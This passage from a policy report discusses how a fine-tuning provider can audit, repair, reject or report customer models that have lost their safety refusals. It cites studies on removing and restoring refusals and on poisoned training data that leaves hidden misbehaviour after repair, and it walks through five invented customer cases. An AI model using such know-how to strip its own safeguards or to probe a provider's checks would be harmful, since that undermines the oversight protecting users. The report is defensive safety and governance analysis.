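Here Π keeps only the part of h that is most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength. For a harmless request, Πh should be small, so the output should barely change.

Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on medical, legal and financial models and report better refusal of harmful requests, with a negligible change in false refusals. In a preliminary test without Π on a medical Llama-2 model, an automated attack's success rate fell from 31% to 4%. But that model already refused every plain harmful request before the repair, so the result shows greater resistance to attack rather than recovery from severe drift.

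A repair can restore a model's refusals of general harmful requests without removing the harmful behavior in the customer's own field. When Seth and colleagues repaired their credit-risk assistant, its refusal rate on general harmful requests rose to 93.5%, slightly above the starting model's. But it still cited attributes such as sex or religion in 91.7% of its answers on the lending test, down from 95.8%. A further correction while the model was running reduced this only to 83.3%.

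The provider therefore has to retest the model in the customer's field and check what it says when it doesn't refuse. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrote a death threat after training on Dolly but not before, even though the trained model was less harmful overall on their main measure. Safety also varies between identical training runs, so a repair that barely passes may fail if the provider has to repeat it.

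### Repairing every job or only flagged ones

If the provider repairs every fine-tuned model, it accuses nobody and also covers the unsafe models its checks miss. In the example with 10,000 jobs, 1,045 models came from malicious customers or had drifted. The auditing agent flagged 227 of them, so repairing only flagged models would leave the other 818 unrepaired.

The extra computing time can be small. Surgery added three minutes to a training run of about 11 minutes. Both Surgery and Antibody improved maths accuracy when the file contained nothing harmful, so honest customers would have benefited from either defence on that task.

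But many jobs don't need repair. Eiras and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on seven ordinary task datasets, such as multiple-choice questions and school maths, and none made the model comply with any request in their main harmful set. Repair can also make a model less safe or less useful. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, trained four models to comply with harmful requests and then tried to restore refusals in two of them, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Gemma 2 had resisted most attempts to weaken it, and three of the six repair methods made it less safe. The most effective method overall made Llama 3.1 noticeably less useful.

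Repairing every job by mixing in safety examples from the start also hides evidence. The provider never sees what the customer's data would have done alone, so it can't use the finished model to tell a careless customer from one with clean data. Repairing the model after training avoids this, because the provider can audit it first.

A reasonable compromise is for the provider to mix a small number of matched safety examples into every ordinary job, audit the resulting model, and save stronger repairs for models that fall outside their baseline. The provider should tell customers about the added examples and let those with a legitimate need apply to leave some out.

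### Whether a customer's reaction to repair reveals intent

If a provider restores a flagged model's refusals, an ordinary customer will probably be happy as long as the model still does its job, while a malicious customer, who wanted the refusals gone, will probably try to remove them again. If this difference were reliable, a provider could identify malicious customers by repairing every flagged model and seeing who undid the repair.

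No published study appears to have tested this idea on customers. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed and restored one model's refusals over five rounds. Both tasks became harder over the rounds, and the model gradually became less useful. Because the researchers played both sides, the experiment doesn't show how an honest customer would react.

Honest customers could undo a repair by accident. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), four models had become safe through additional fine-tuning, but further training on 400 harmless conversations removed that safety from all four. One model went from 0.09 to 0.83 on a scale where higher scores mean more harmful answers. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same training, so safety added late may be less durable than safety from the original developer. An insurer that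 trains its repaired model on next month's claim reports could therefore look as though it had undone the repair on purpose.

Undoing a repair would still be some evidence of malice. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of malicious customers undo a repair and 15% of honest ones do, by accident or for good reason. Of the 28 malicious and 289 honest customers flagged in the example, 17 malicious and 43 honest ones would undo it, so the probability of malice would rise from 9% among all flagged customers to 28% among those who undid the repair. That justifies a human review but not a ban. A malicious customer who knew about the test could also accept the repair and open another account.

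Security and moderation customers have good reasons to object to having a model's refusals restored, because the repaired model might refuse to analyse malware or to write the abuse needed to test a filter. The particular refusals a customer objects to are probably better evidence of its intent than the fact that it objects. A moderation firm, for example, needs threats and abuse but doesn't need bomb-making instructions. The provider could offer to restore every refusal except those that block the customer's stated task, and ask any customer who declines to explain why.

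### How much to tell a rejected customer

OpenAI and Microsoft both tell customers which categories their model failed. OpenAI's report is more useful because it has 13 categories to Microsoft's four, and a category such as "illicit" narrows the problem further than "violence". Customers can also retrieve detailed results, which OpenAI suggests using to decide what to target in further training. It refers customers to its published rules on model behaviour for examples.

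In its message, Microsoft asks the customer to "review your training data set and resubmit the job". That is good advice for the game studio, whose file contains threats. But the insurer, which needs to add refusals rather than delete data, could spend days looking for bad claim reports that don't exist. Neither provider promises in its guide to identify which test requests the model answered or which training examples caused it to answer them.

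A more detailed explanation of a flag helps honest customers, but it also helps malicious ones find out what the checks miss. Telling the studio which of its own chats contain threats carries little risk, because it reveals little about the provider's tests, and anyone who wrote harmful examples on purpose already knows where they are. Publishing exact scores, thresholds or test requests is much riskier, because a customer could submit one version after another and see how the score changes.

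A provider could reasonably tell every rejected customer which category of problem it found, whether the problem lies in the data or only in the trained model, and what kind of fix usually works. It could identify openly harmful examples in the customer's file but withhold the scores of harmless-looking ones. Limiting resubmissions, with human review after the second or third failure, would make it harder for an attacker to find a version that passes by trial and error. If the provider offers to repair the model for the customer, most honest customers won't need more detail.

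### Legal duties to give reasons and hear appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act may cover part of this process. Under Article 17, a hosting service, which stores information that users provide, must give reasons if it removes a user's content or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. It must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision.

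Article 20 also gives users at least six months to complain to the company free of charge, and the company can't use automation alone to decide the complaint. But the article applies only to online platforms, which make users' information available to the public, and the Act exempts most small firms.

The Act doesn't mention fine-tuning, so how it applies is open to interpretation. A provider that stores customers' training files is arguably hosting them, and a customer whose account it suspends over a file would have a fair claim to an explanation under Article 17. The claim is weaker when the provider withholds a trained model, because the customer supplied the data but not the model. Article 20 probably doesn't apply, since the provider doesn't publish the files. OpenAI's report under the Act leaves out its fine-tuning service, which suggests that the company doesn't think these duties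 cover it.

Providers can offer an appeal even when no law requires one. An appeal is useful only if the reviewer did not make the original decision and has the power to reverse it.

Article 18 of the Act also requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. A file containing plans to attack a named person could trigger this duty. The marketing agency's password-stealing emails would not, because fraud alone doesn't threaten life or safety, so the provider could choose whether to report the agency.

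### Decisions on the five customers

Each of the five invented customers has a model that answers 30% of harmful test requests. The provider has their files, stated purposes and replies, but doesn't know their intentions.

| Customer | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Repair, retest and release | The model still fails after repair |
| Game studio | Reject the file, name the bad chats and invite a clean version | The studio uploads the same file again |
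| Medical-software company | Help it remove the planted answers, then train again from the starting model | Evidence that someone at the company planted them |
| Moderation firm | Human review, then release with limits | The firm can't show that it runs a filter |
| Marketing agency | Refuse the job, and suspend the account if the agency can't explain the file | A credible and checkable purpose |

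**The insurer** needs about 50 safety examples written as claim reports. The retest should include real reports of arson and injury, because a summariser that refuses those is useless to an insurer. The repair may take a few days, during which the provider can let the insurer use the model behind a good filter. The provider should put nothing on the insurer's record.

The provider sends the game studio a list of the offending chats and reminds it of the instruction to check its data. Once the studio has removed those chats, the provider trains a new model with the usual safety examples. If the studio sends the same file again, the provider should refuse the job, and can suspend the account if this keeps happening.

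**The medical-software company** should get a new model trained without the planted answers, which is safer than repairing the poisoned one. Dubiński and colleagues found that a repaired model could behave well on standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled its bad training data. The provider should also warn whoever hosts the public collection, since other customers may have downloaded it.

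**The moderation firm** couldn't use its model if the provider restored every refusal. The provider can instead add safety examples for everything except threats and abuse, then check that the model writes these but still refuses to help with weapons or fraud. None of the repair studies tested this kind of selective repair, so it may not work cleanly. The firm should also accept the same limits on who can use the model as it would under tiered access. If the firm can't show that it has a filter to test, the provider should refuse the job but leave the account open.

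The provider shouldn't repair the marketing agency's model, because a repair might restore refusals of bomb-making requests and leave the model just as good at stealing passwords. The provider should first rule out an innocent explanation for the fake bank emails in the agency's file. Some firms send fake phishing emails to a client's staff, with the client's permission, to train them. Such a firm could name the client, and the provider could check.

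If the agency has no such client, the provider should suspend the account, because the contradiction between the file and the stated purpose is good evidence that the next job would be malicious. The file alone doesn't show that anyone has lost money, so the provider should keep its records and report the agency if it finds signs of victims.
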